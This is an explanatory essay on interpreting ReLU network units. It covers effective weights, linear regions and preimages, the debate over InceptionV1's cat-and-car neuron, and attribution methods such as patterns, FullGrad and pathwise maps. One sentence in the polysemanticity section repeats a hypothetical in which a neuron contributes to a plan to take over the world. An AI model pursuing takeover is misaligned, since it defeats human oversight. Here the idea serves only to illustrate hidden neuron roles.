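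This conclusion relies on what the three faces share and how they differ, and neither is reliable evidence about the unit. A feature can affect the unit even if it differs between inputs with equal activations. The inputs (3, 2) and (2, 0) give the same z and differ in x₂, yet lowering x₂ from 2 to 1.5 at the first input raises z to 2.5. Similarly, faces with different eyebrows could have equal activations because a difference in the mouth makes up for the difference in the eyebrows. Inputs can also share a feature that doesn't affect their activations. For example, (2, 0) and (−2, 0) both have x₂ = 0, but raising x₂ to 0.5 at either of them has no effect.

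Montúfar and colleagues also don't compare these faces with ones that leave the unit off. If most faces in the dataset have open eyes, three chosen at random probably will too. The paper doesn't give the unit's range either, so 2.5 could be a strong response or an ordinary one.

Making the activations exactly equal adds little. Each search began close to the target, so unless the unit's weights were very small, each constructed image should be a training face plus a faint copy of u. An exact match is also easy to get. If one face gives an activation below 2.5 and another gives one above it, some blend of the two gives exactly 2.5, because the activation changes continuously as one face is blended into the other. The experiment mostly contributes the choice of three training faces, which one could make without constructing any images.

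Montúfar and colleagues add that each constructed face probably has an open set of inputs around it that the unit identifies with the sets around the other faces. This is almost always true of a single unit, because their definition then requires little more than equal values. For example, a disc of radius 0.1 around (3, 2) gives every value of z between about 1.86 and 2.14, and so does a disc of radius 0.14 around (2, 0). The unit therefore identifies the two discs, although no fold relates them. The definition is harder to meet for a whole layer, which has many outputs to match.

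One can test the claim about eyebrows by raising the eyebrows in one of the faces and leaving every other pixel alone. If d is the difference between the two images, the effective weights predict a change of u·d, and a forward pass gives the actual change even if the edit crosses into another region. If the unit is invariant to eyebrows, the change should be close to zero for many faces, and much smaller than the change from closing the mouth. Montúfar and colleagues report no such calculation, although the linear maps needed for the prediction were already in their figure. Their reading may well be right, but three faces are too few to establish it.

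### One unit compared with a whole layer

The preimage of an output is the set of all inputs that produce it. Fixing the value of one unit puts a single condition on the input image, while fixing every output of a layer puts many. Two images that agree on a whole layer are therefore far more alike to the network than two that agree on one unit.

The first layer of the worked network outputs (3, 0, 1) at (3, 2). When a unit is on, its output equals its weighted sum, so h₁ = 3 requires x₁ = 3 and h₃ = 1 requires x₂ = 2. No other input gives this output. The input (−3, 2) gives (0, 3, 1), so the first layer's output differs between two inputs that the unit above it treats alike. At (2, 0) the output is (2, 0, 0). When a unit is off, its weighted sum can be any value up to zero, so x₁ must be 2 but x₂ can be anything up to 1. No input gives (1, 1, 0), since h₁ and h₂ are never on together. *Geometry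 of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) lists the same possibilities for any rectifier layer: a preimage can be empty, a single point or a whole domain.

*The Preimage of Rectifier Network Activities* (Carlsson, Azizpour and colleagues, 2017) describes a procedure for computing a layer's complete preimages from the weights of a fully connected network. In general, these preimages are made of flat pieces and can have several separate branches, like the two bent lines on which z = 2.

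In *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (2018), Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues worked out how large the preimage is for a single layer. If the units that are on have as many linearly independent filters as there are input dimensions, the preimage is one point. Otherwise, some directions usually remain free. The preimage is bounded only if moving far enough in any free direction turns on a unit that was off, which requires more off units than free directions. Standard linear programming software can check this condition.

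They applied the test to a network trained on MNIST with 3,500 units in its first layer. They chose this width so that about as many units would be on as an image has pixels (784). Test images that turned on fewer than 723 units had unbounded preimages. Between 723 and 784 units, some preimages were bounded and others were not. Above 784, the preimage was presumably the image itself.

Using a network with only 100 units in its first layer, Behrmann and colleagues altered an image of a 3 to look like a 6, and again to look like a 4, without changing the output of any of the 100 units. The higher layers receive the same numbers for all three images, so the network's output is also the same. This is possible because 100 units fix at most 100 of the image's 784 dimensions.

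A 3 can be changed into a 6 while meeting 100 conditions at once, so a single condition on a third-layer unit allows much larger changes. The inputs that give the faces unit an activation of 2.5 must include countless images that are not faces. Montúfar and colleagues found only faces because they started from faces and took small steps.

Leaky ReLU never sends two pre-activations to the same value, so it cannot merge inputs by switching off. Behrmann and colleagues point out that it gives approximate rather than exact invariance, since large changes to the input can still have very small effects. They used backpropagation to compute the linear map of a whole layer, then found its singular values, which measure how strongly the layer responds to changes in different directions. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the smaller singular values shrank considerably over the first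 five layers, so the later of these layers barely responded to some changes in the image. The matrix of a single unit has only one row, u, so its one non-zero singular value is the length of u, and the unit does not respond to changes perpendicular to u.

Research on perception calls such inputs metamers. *MAME*, a paper on finding metamers with the help of human feedback, defines them as physically different stimuli that a given system processes as equivalent. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used metamers of artificial networks to compare their invariances with those of biological networks, and found that they diverge. Readings such as the one about mouths and eyebrows therefore need care, because a person looking at three images will notice the similarities that matter to people, while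 the unit may depend on different ones.

### Applying the same change to both inputs

Two equal values are more informative if they stay equal when both inputs change in the same way. In the worked network, z is 2 at (3, 2), (−3, 2) and (2, 0). Raising x₂ by 0.5 lowers z to 1.5 at the first two inputs, so they still match each other, but z stays at 2 at the third.

*Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026) turns this into a general condition for when changing a network's internal state can replace changing its input. For example, one might rotate an object's hue inside the network and get the result that the altered image would have produced. A consistent rule for doing so exists only if any two inputs with the same internal state still share a state after both inputs are altered, because the rule cannot turn one state into two different ones.

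Sun tested the condition on four pretrained vision networks. For each network, Sun took pairs of inputs whose outputs were among the closest 1% of all pairs and applied the same change to both inputs. Between 25% and 46% of the pairs stayed that close when the change was a hue rotation, and between 58% and 82% did when it was heat diffusion, which blurs the image. Near-equal outputs therefore stayed near-equal much more often than the 1% expected by chance, but rotating the hue broke most of the matches.

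A second result in the paper concerns changes that carry inputs from one linear region to another. Let T be a linear transformation of the input, such as flipping an image left to right. Suppose it takes inputs from region r, where the unit's map is (u_r, c_r), to region s, where it is (u_s, c_s). Sun's criterion covers a whole layer and any fixed linear change of its outputs. For a single unit whose pre-activation should not change at all, it reduces to two equations:

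u_r = u_s T and c_r = c_s.

In the worked network, let T reverse the sign of x₁. Above x₂ = 1, T turns the left map, (−1, −1), into the right map, (1, −1), and both biases are 1. Below x₂ = 1, T turns the left map, (−1, 0), into the right map, (1, 0), and both biases are 0. The unit is therefore exactly invariant to T at every input.

Comparing a unit's linear maps at two inputs is much more useful than finding two inputs with equal activations. For example, to check whether a unit in the faces network ignores left-right reflection, we can compute its maps at a face and at the flipped face. The second map should be the mirror image of the first, and the effective biases should be equal. If so, the invariance holds for every face in the first face's linear region whose reflection falls in the flipped face's region.

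Sun gives two small examples showing that you can't tell whether a transformation has a regular effect just by checking whether the activation pattern changes. In the first, a layer has the outputs max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Its pattern changes whenever x changes sign, but the effect is completely regular because the two outputs just swap places. In the second, the output is max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), and the transformation doubles x₁ and triples x₂. No unit switches, but the output doubles where only the first unit is on and triples where only the second is, so no single factor describes the effect.

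### The cat-and-car neuron

Neuron 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) presented it in *Zoom In* as an example of a polysemantic neuron. They considered whether cats and cars might share some subtle feature, but rejected the idea because images optimised to activate the neuron contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which looked like separate things.

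They regarded such neurons as a major obstacle to understanding networks. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them combines 25 connections that one cannot consider separately.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, then at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew this interpretation in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In passages quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Cammarata describes returning to a familiar grid of images, wondering what one thing they might share, and seeing a V shape. A cat's face tapers to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to the essay, InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose or outline shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

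Further examples fit the new reading. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the nose of a bullet train also activates it. The same article says Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

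This is better evidence than the three faces provide. A neuron for cats and cars would have no reason to respond to a pool table, and the dobermann and the snail show what happens when the point is missing. But the outline alone doesn't clearly explain the 2020 observation that images optimised for the neuron include whiskers and fur, and a full account also has to cover the cat legs. The neuron could respond to any V shape, but more strongly to a furry one.

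Cammarata argues more broadly that neurons seldom combine unrelated concepts. A neuron may start with one concept and then develop offshoots, a process the essay calls recursive generalisation. One neuron in a language model responded to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Cammarata also did a preliminary audit of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative sides of a neuron's activity) in the language model Qwen3-32B, and estimated that about 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

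Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that Nanda thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. If a chain of associations like the one in the "do it yourself" neuron counts as one meaning, very few neurons will have more than one.

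Nanda's other objection would hold even if the V-shape reading were correct. Knowing some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee knowing all of it, because the neuron may do something different in combination with other neurons. In the example that Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

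Researchers disagree on whether single neurons are worth studying. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* treats polysemantic neurons as a reason to describe a network by its linear regions instead. In that approach, the cat and the car could fall in different regions, with no need for a shared feature. However, an untrained network also has linear regions, so having them does not make a network easier to understand. For language models, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, which are separate models trained to break a network's activity into simpler parts. This supports working with neurons directly, although a neuron that takes part in few computations can still have more than one meaning.

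### What effective weights could add

The neurons of InceptionV1 are mostly weighted sums followed by rectifiers, so one could compute the effective weights of 4e:55 for a photograph of a cat face and for one of a car front. The neuron is convolutional and is applied at many positions in each photograph, so one would use the position where it responds most strongly, which lines up the two patches. If the neuron detects a V, both sets of weights should be large along the two arms of the V and relatively small on eyes, fur or headlights.

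A V in both pictures could still come from the photographs alone, because both photographs contain a V and an object's outline can appear in an exact gradient even when the filters are random. Making the same pictures for other neurons in the layer, and for a copy of the network with random weights, would show how much of the V comes from the photographs alone.

One could also apply the cat's map to the patch with the car and compare the result with the neuron's actual pre-activation there. One cat's map may already fail on another cat, so a large error is informative only if it is larger than the errors from applying one cat's map to other cats. If the errors are about the same size, the neuron treats a car much as it treats another cat.

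The neuron could still be detecting a V shape if its maps for the two photographs differ. A pale cat against a dark background and a dark car against a pale road have opposite contrast along the same outline, so detecting the outline in both could require opposite pixel weights. The unit in the worked network that measures the size of x₁ likewise has opposite maps, (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The neuron may also detect the V through different lower units in the two photographs, such as units that respond to fur edges in one and metal edges in the other.

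Edits to the photographs would be more decisive. One could round off the cat's chin while keeping its fur and whiskers, or remove the fur and whiskers while keeping the outline, and make similar changes to the car. One can predict the effect of each small edit from the effective weights and measure the effect of large edits with forward passes. If the outline accounts for most of the response in both photographs, the 2020 description was wrong about this neuron. If the response to the cat depends on whiskers and the response to the car on its shiny surface, the neuron is still polysemantic in the original sense. A mixed result seems quite possible. Whether the neuron is polysemantic would then depend on how much variation a single concept may include, which Nanda and Cammarata disagree about.

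## What the weights, contributions and bias in the picture mean

The effective weights of the cat-and-car neuron would show which pixels can change its pre-activation. Separate pictures are needed to show which pixels produced a particular pre-activation and how the pixels in a dataset tend to vary as the neuron responds more strongly. These three pictures can differ even for a unit that computes one fixed weighted sum.

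### Weights and contributions

A pixel's contribution to the sum u·x + c is its value xᵢ times its effective weight uᵢ. At (3, 2) in the worked network, the effective weights are 1 and −1, so the contributions are 3 and −2. Adding these to the effective bias, c = 1, gives z = 2.

A picture of the contributions is better known as gradient times input. Lim, Jo and colleagues point out in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) that in a ReLU network this method returns exactly the products in the local linear map.

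The weights are fixed within a region, but the contributions change with the input. The input (100, 99) is in the same region as (3, 2) and has the same z, but its contributions are 100 and −99. A black pixel in an MNIST image has the value 0, so it contributes nothing, even if its weight is so large that brightening it would change the unit's value a lot. A contribution picture of a digit is therefore blank outside the strokes and tends to look like the digit, whatever the unit responds to.

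Contributions also depend on which brightness counts as zero. Suppose a program subtracts 2 from x₂ before the network receives it, and we adjust the bias of h₃ to keep the unit's function the same. The contribution of x₂ at (3, 2) is now 0 instead of −2, and the effective bias is −1 instead of 1. The weights and z stay the same. Many image programs subtract an average brightness, so readers need to know how the image was prepared to interpret a contribution picture.

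### Whether the picture is a template

Montúfar and colleagues interpret the weights in a third way. They write that, within the region, u "shows the pattern (template) to which the unit responds", because u·x measures how well x and u match. This is true for small changes to x, since the pre-activation rises fastest along u.

However, the map may not apply to any input that looks like u. The map with u = (1, −1) and c = 1 applies where x₁ is positive and x₂ is above 1, and no multiple of u meets both conditions. At the input (1, −1), the map gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, but the unit's actual pre-activation is 1. An input also doesn't have to resemble u to produce a high value, because c and the input's overall brightness affect the result. The vector (100, 99) is almost at right angles to u, yet it gives the same z as (3, 2).

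The word "template" can also mislead, because a pixel with a large weight is not always part of what the unit detects, even if the unit is purely linear.

### Weights that cancel a distractor

Researchers who study brain recordings often train a linear classifier on many measurement channels and use its weights to infer where in the brain a process takes place. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that the weights can mislead, with serious consequences if, for instance, a surgeon uses them to decide where to cut. In their simplest example, channel x₁ records the signal of interest plus a distractor, such as the heartbeat, and x₂ records only the distractor. Since x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly, the best weights are (1, −1), which make x₂ look as important as x₁ even though x₂ contains none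 of the signal.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, use the same example to criticise pictures of neural networks. They write the data as

x = y(1, 0) + ε(1, 1),

where y is the signal and ε is the strength of the distractor. The weights have to give 1 for the signal direction (1, 0) and 0 for the distractor direction (1, 1), and only (1, −1) does both. These happen to be the worked unit's effective weights at (3, 2).

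Multiplying the weights by the input still leaves the distractor in the picture. If y is 0.5 and ε is 3, the input is (3.5, 3) and the contributions are 3.5 and −3. The signal accounts for 0.5 and 0 of these, and the distractor for 3 and −3. The distractor's two parts cancel in the sum but dominate the picture.

In two dimensions, the distractor alone determines the direction of the weights. Changing the signal only rescales them or reverses their sign:

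| Signal direction | Distractor direction | Weights that recover y |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, −0.5) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, −2) |
| (1, 0.5) | (1, 1) | (2, −2) |

The weight on an uninformative channel can also be positive, and larger than the weight on an informative one. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in x₁, but the noise in x₁ and x₂ is negatively correlated. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for x₁ and 0.04 for x₂. It rises to 0.92 for the output of the best linear classifier, which gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁.

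The weights correctly describe the effect of editing single pixels, but a person looking at the picture usually wants to know which things in the world the unit responds to. If someone edits the image file and raises x₂ by 1, the output of the unit with weights (1, −1) falls by 1. If the distractor itself becomes stronger by 1, both pixels rise by 1 and the output stays the same.

Statisticians call a variable like x₂ a suppressor. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, suggest that lighting and weather could act as suppressors in images. In the faces network, negative weights on the cheeks might mean that the unit detects dark cheeks, or that it subtracts the overall lighting from its measurement of the mouth. The weights would be the same in both cases, so choosing between the two readings requires data.

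The objection is weaker if the noise at each pixel is independent of the rest, because no weighting can then use one pixel to cancel the noise at another. Kindermans and colleagues note that, if the noise is also equally strong everywhere, the smallest weight vector that recovers the signal points in the signal's direction. Photographs are far from this case, however, because their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

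### Estimating the pattern from data

The remedy that Haufe and colleagues propose is to compute how each channel varies with the unit's value. For a single unit with weights u, the pattern is

a = cov(x, z) / var(z) = Σu / (u·Σu),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Entry i of a is the slope of a straight line fitted to pixel i as a function of z. In other words, it gives the average change in the pixel when z is higher by 1.

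Suppose the signal in the two-pixel example has variance 1 and the distractor has variance 4. Then x₁ has variance 5, x₂ has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. Multiplying this covariance matrix by the weights (1, −1) gives (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). Dividing by the variance of z, which is 1, gives the pattern (1, 0). This is the direction of the signal, and x₂ correctly gets zero.

Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on simulated 64-channel recordings, in which they mixed a weak signal, whose pattern they had chosen, with a much stronger distractor and noise. Over 100 datasets, the estimated patterns correlated with the true one at between 0.96 and 0.99. The classifier weights reached only 0.44, or 0.76 with an L2 penalty on large weights. Even with the penalty, which Montúfar and colleagues also used on their faces network, large weights remained in a corner of the grid that contained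 only the distractor.

The pattern can mislead in the opposite way. Suppose a third pixel is an exact copy of the signal y and has a weight of zero. Its entry in the pattern is 1 because it varies perfectly with z, but changing it has no effect on the unit. A pattern describes the unit and the dataset together, and it can't be used to predict the effect of an edit.

The pattern also depends on how well the unit isolates the signal. With the weights (1, −0.5), the output is the signal plus half the distractor, and the pattern becomes (1.5, 1). Haufe and colleagues treat this leakage as an error because they want to locate a known process in the brain. For a hidden unit, the leakage is a fact about the unit rather than an error, since nobody specified a signal for it to extract.

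A single pattern for the whole dataset fails when the unit's map changes across the data. If the inputs to the worked network are spread symmetrically around x₁ = 0, x₁ has no covariance with |x₁|. If the two inputs also vary independently, the pattern's entry for x₁ is zero, as it was in the average of the four maps.

### Patterns in a deep network

Kindermans and colleagues deal with changing maps by estimating a pattern for each neuron separately, in terms of the layer directly below. Their method, PatternNet, then runs the usual backward pass with these patterns in place of the weights. A rectifier has to cancel distractors only when it is on, so they use a separate pattern for that case:

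a₊ = (E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y]) / (w·(E₊[xy] − E₊[x]E[y])).

Here x is the neuron's input from the layer below, w its weights on that layer and y its pre-activation. E is an average over all inputs, and E₊ is an average over those that turn the neuron on.

To test whether distractors matter in practice, Kindermans and colleagues estimated each neuron's signal in VGG-16, subtracted it from the neuron's input, and measured how well a linear function of the remainder could still predict the neuron's pre-activation. The better the estimate, the less accurate this prediction should be. Using the weights as the direction of the signal removed some of the information in the first layer, but in higher layers it did little better than a random direction. The patterns removed much more, but they had an advantage because the researchers had derived them from the same criterion, though on different images.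 The poor result for the weights is harder to dismiss. It concerns weights on the layer below rather than effective weights on pixels, but effective weights are products of those same weights.

In a second test, they blanked out patches of the image in the order given by each method and recorded how fast the classifier's confidence fell. The patterns with a separate case for active neurons did best by a wide margin. Gradient times input did slightly better than the weights, and simple covariance patterns did worse. A pattern can therefore capture a neuron's signal well by one measure and still rank image patches badly.

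Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, report that PatternNet has shown weaknesses on non-linear test problems with suppressors. Their method, PatternLocal, works on one input at a time. It takes a linear approximation of the model around that input, such as the gradient, and computes the covariances from nearby training examples, giving closer ones more weight.

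In one example, the inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. Where s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, the gradient is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor x₃ gets as much weight as x₁. PatternLocal gives a multiple of (1, 2, 0), so x₃ gets no weight.

The exact zero depends on the nearby examples having the same covariances as the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the examples may be spread about equally in all directions. The pattern is then proportional to the weights, and its entry for x₃ is no longer zero. The neighbourhood therefore has to be large enough to show how the pixels vary together, but small enough for one linear map to apply throughout.

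Estimating a covariance is a serious difficulty for effective weights, because even on MNIST hardly any two training images share a map, and a single example isn't enough. Gjølbye and colleagues group pixels into larger patches so that they need less data. On synthetic images in which they knew the relevant pixels, PatternLocal consistently beat the other methods. However, they had first tuned every method on images from the same benchmark, which isn't possible with ordinary photographs because the relevant pixels aren't known.

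### What to do with the bias

The effective bias is a single number that doesn't correspond to any pixel. Leaving it out of the picture is simplest, and harmless if the picture is only meant to show the effect of small changes, but the bias is needed to explain the unit's value. For example, the MNIST unit of Szymanski and colleagues whose bias was −45.1 for a 7 and 5.7 for a 0 had nearly equal pre-activations for the two images (85.6 and 88.5), but the pixels contributed 130.7 for the 7 and 82.8 for the 0.

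Szymanski and colleagues print the pre-activation and the bias above each picture. This takes almost no space, loses no information and lets a reader check the sum.

They also describe a way to spread the bias over the pixels. They define the neuron's centre as

p = x − (z / (u·u)) u,

which is the nearest point to x where the map gives zero. The contribution of pixel i is then uᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ), and these contributions add up to z with nothing left over. At (3, 2), z is 2 and u·u is 2, so the centre is (3, 2) − (1, −1) = (2, 3). The contributions are 1 × (3 − 2) = 1 and −1 × (2 − 3) = 1.

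Without the centre, the contributions were 3 and −2, so x₂ has gone from lowering the unit's value to raising it. Substituting the formula for p shows that each contribution equals z·uᵢ²/(u·u), so every pixel with a non-zero weight gets the same sign as z. The picture contains only the squares of the weights, scaled to add up to z, so it doesn't show the direction of each pixel's effect, which is usually the most useful part.

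The centre may also lie outside the region where the map holds. For example, a unit with pre-activation max(0, x) + 1 has the centre −1 for the input x = 1, but its pre-activation at −1 is 1, not 0. Szymanski and colleagues acknowledge that pictures of these contributions for active neurons add nothing to existing methods. They use the centre mainly as a step towards a different picture built from inactive neurons.

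### Tracing the bias to its layers

Another option is to trace the bias back to the hidden units it came from, as in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*. At (3, 2) in the worked network, the whole effective bias comes from h₃. This makes the contribution of x₂ easier to understand, because h₃ responds only to the amount by which x₂ exceeds 1. The −2 from x₂ and the +1 from the bias add up to the total effect of h₃, which lowers z by 1.

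For some inputs, the output comes entirely from the bias terms. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which equals 1 at x = 2. The rectifier is off there, so the weight is zero and a picture of it would be blank. In the full list of terms, the outer bias accounts for the entire value. They also find that in practical networks the constants from batch normalisation are often much larger than the ordinary biases, so leaving out these constants could distort the account considerably.

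In a convolutional network, a filter's bias applies at every position, so its terms form a grid that one can draw over the image. Srinivas and Fleuret add the grids from all the convolutional layers to the contributions of the pixels, making a single picture called FullGrad. Before adding, they take absolute values, rescale each grid to the range from 0 to 1 and enlarge it to the size of the image. The values in the picture no longer add up to the output, and the picture leaves out the biases of fully connected layers.

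FullGrad did well in a test on ImageNet photographs that blacked out the pixels each method ranked as least important. Blacking out the pixels FullGrad ranked lowest changed the output the least. It did poorly when used to select which pixels to erase to turn an 8 into a 3, a task where signs matter, and improved without the step of taking absolute values. For a hidden unit, the separate signed grids are probably more useful than the sum.

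### Why one picture cannot do everything

Srinivas and Fleuret also proved that, in general, no picture with one number per pixel can be complete and also have weak dependence. A picture is complete if one can recover the output from the picture and the input. It has weak dependence if it depends only on the weights and bias of the linear region, and so stays the same throughout that region.

The picture cannot determine the unit's output, because with D pixels the linear map has D weights and a bias, while the picture can hold only D numbers. Two different maps must therefore produce the same picture, and they give different outputs on most inputs in the region. This argument assumes that the picture varies continuously with the weights and bias, since otherwise two numbers could be packed into one by interleaving their digits. The limit does not apply to networks without biases, because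 their effective weights alone give the output.

Two inputs from the same region of the example network show what each kind of picture leaves out. In this example, the integrated gradients path starts at (0, 0).

| Picture | At (3, 2), where z = 2 | At (5, 3), where z = 3 | Same throughout the region? | Adds up to z? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective weights | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | Yes | No |
| Gradient times input | 3, −2 | 5, −3 | No | Only with the bias |
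| Contributions from the centre | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | 3, −1 | 5, −2 | No | Yes |

Integrated gradients gives sensible values here, since −1 and −2 are exactly the amounts that h₃ subtracts. But its path crosses other regions, whose maps affect the result. Srinivas and Fleuret describe a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. Integrated gradients gives x₁ the larger share at (4, 4) but x₂ the larger share at (1.5, 1.5), even though x₁ has three times the weight of x₂ at both points.

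The full list of pixel weights and bias terms has both properties because it contains more than D numbers. The pair (u, c) also has both properties, and for a single unit it is much shorter than the full list. A picture of u with c printed beside it is therefore a complete record of the unit's map in that region.

### Splitting the map by hidden units

Even a complete map can hide contributions that cancel. Lim and colleagues work through a small network in which two first-layer units are on at the input (1, 4). The route through one contributes −x₁ + x₂, and the route through the other contributes −x₁ − x₂ + 4, which add up to −2x₁ + 4. Both routes depend on x₂, but with opposite signs, so its effective weight is zero and a picture of the weights would suggest that the network doesn't use it.

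The pathwise method computes a separate linear map for each path, which is a connected set of hidden units. The map includes only connections that pass through those units. In the worked network at (3, 2), the path through h₁ has weights (1, 0) and no bias, so it contributes 3. The path through h₃ has weights (0, −1) and a bias of 1, so it contributes −1. The two maps add up to the unit's full map. In deeper networks, the biases of higher layers don't belong to any single path from the input, so one has to add them separately.

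The number of paths is enormous, so Lim and colleagues select a few. They work down from the output, keeping the hidden units that most strongly favour the chosen class over the other classes. In a photograph of a fox, one path highlighted the eyes and another an ear. To explain a hidden unit instead of a class, one could draw a separate map for each of the strongest units in the layer below.

A selected path describes only part of the computation. At (1, 4), Lim and colleagues keep the route −x₁ + x₂ because it supports the positive class, and they regard the full map as mixing conflicting signals. The selected route implies that raising x₂ to 4.5 would raise the output by 0.5, but the output stays at 3, as the full map predicts. Like guided backpropagation, discarding the opposing route makes the explanation more consistent but less accurate about how the output changes.

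They tested the method on a VGG-16 adapted to ten ImageNet classes, by adding or removing pixels in the order of importance given by each picture. A higher score is better for insertion and a lower one for deletion.

| Picture | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.822 | 0.255 |
| Gradient times input | 0.883 | 0.215 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.176 |
| Pathwise | 0.936 | 0.179 |

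The pathwise pictures had the best insertion score of the seven methods tested, but integrated gradients and a variant that starts from a blurred image did slightly better on deletion. Gradient times input beat the saliency map on both measures. This is to be expected because the tests add or remove whole pixels. Removing a pixel removes its contribution, which is small if the pixel is already close to zero, however large its weight.

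## Testing how far a map holds

Inserting or deleting whole pixels usually moves an image out of the linear region where its map is exact. To know which changes the map can predict, we need to find where that region ends. The effective weights of the lower units contain this information, but a picture of the unit being studied does not show it.

### Writing the region as inequalities

A unit's map can change only when a unit in a lower layer switches on or off. Each lower unit i has its own linear map, (uᵢ, cᵢ). If it is on, it stays on as long as uᵢ·x + cᵢ ≥ 0, and if it is off, it stays off as long as uᵢ·x + cᵢ ≤ 0. The region consists of the inputs that meet the applicable condition for every lower unit.

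At (3, 2) in the worked network, h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₃ = max(0, x₂ − 1) are on and h₂ = max(0, −x₁) is off, so the conditions are

x₁ ≥ 0, −x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ − 1 ≥ 0.

The first two conditions are the same, so one is redundant. The region is everything to the right of x₁ = 0 and above x₂ = 1.

In a network with more layers, the map of a second-layer unit holds only while the first layer's activation pattern stays the same. The list already includes the conditions for the first layer.

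Chu, Hu and colleagues prove in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) that such a region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. Their method, OpenBox, stores a linear classifier and the inequalities that bound its region for each new activation pattern it finds in the training set. They count two inequalities per hidden unit because a linear piece of an activation function can have both a lower and an upper end, though a ReLU needs only one.

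OpenBox was tested on pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, using networks with only ten hidden units. Of the 1,024 possible activation patterns, 78 occurred in the network that separated ankle boots from bags, and 23 in the one that separated coats from pullovers. About half of the sampled test images had exactly the same map as their nearest neighbour. Shared maps were far rarer in the larger networks of Sattelberg and colleagues, so they were probably common here because the networks were small.

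Chu and colleagues also draw the walls of a region. The weights of a wall are the effective weights of the lower unit that switches there, so the picture shows which pixels keep the input in its region. They first remove the redundant inequalities, which is practical only for small networks because checking each inequality means solving a separate optimisation problem. In *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) needed 4,640 inequalities, including two for the permitted range of each pixel, to describe one region of an MNIST network with 3,072 hidden units.

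### The distance to the nearest wall

The pre-activation of lower unit i changes fastest along uᵢ, at a rate equal to the length of uᵢ. The distance from x to the wall where that unit switches is therefore

|zᵢ| / ‖uᵢ‖,

where ‖uᵢ‖ is the length of uᵢ. At (3, 2) in the worked network, the three distances are as follows.

| Lower unit | Pre-activation | Effective weights | Distance to its wall |
|---|---|---|---|
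| h₁ | 3 | (1, 0) | 3 |
| h₂ | −3 | (−1, 0) | 3 |
| h₃ | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The smallest distance is 1, so the map z = x₁ − x₂ + 1 holds at every input less than 1 away from (3, 2). The nearest point on a wall is (3, 1).

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) prove in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* that the smallest of these distances is the radius of the largest ball around x that fits inside the region. They take the minimum over all the hidden units because they study the network's output. The map of a single hidden unit depends only on the layers below it, so its region is at least as large.

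The map may hold over a larger range than this, because crossing a wall does not always change it. In the six-unit network described earlier, two lower units switch at the same wall and their effects cancel. A lower unit may also connect to the unit under study only through units that are off, so its switching has no effect on the map. If all of a lower unit's effective weights are zero, it has no wall nearby, and leaving it out avoids dividing by zero. Max pooling adds walls where the two largest pre-activations in a window are equal. The distance to such a wall is the difference between the two pre-activations divided by the length of the difference between their effective weights.

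The calculation needs the effective weights of every lower unit. For a third-layer unit above two layers of 1,000 units, computing them with backward passes takes 2,000 passes. Lee and colleagues instead recover all the gradients exactly by sending a set of specially constructed inputs forward through the network in parallel. The number of inputs grows with the number of pixels rather than the number of units.

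Testing one particular change takes much less computation. One can run the network on the changed image and compare the states of the lower units with those for the original. If none has switched, both images lie in the same region, and because the region is convex, the map is exact at every point on the straight line between them. For example, (3, 2) and (100, 99) have the same units on, so the map holds all the way between them, although the nearest wall is only 1 away from (3, 2). To find how far the map holds in a given direction, one can repeat the comparison, halving the interval each time.

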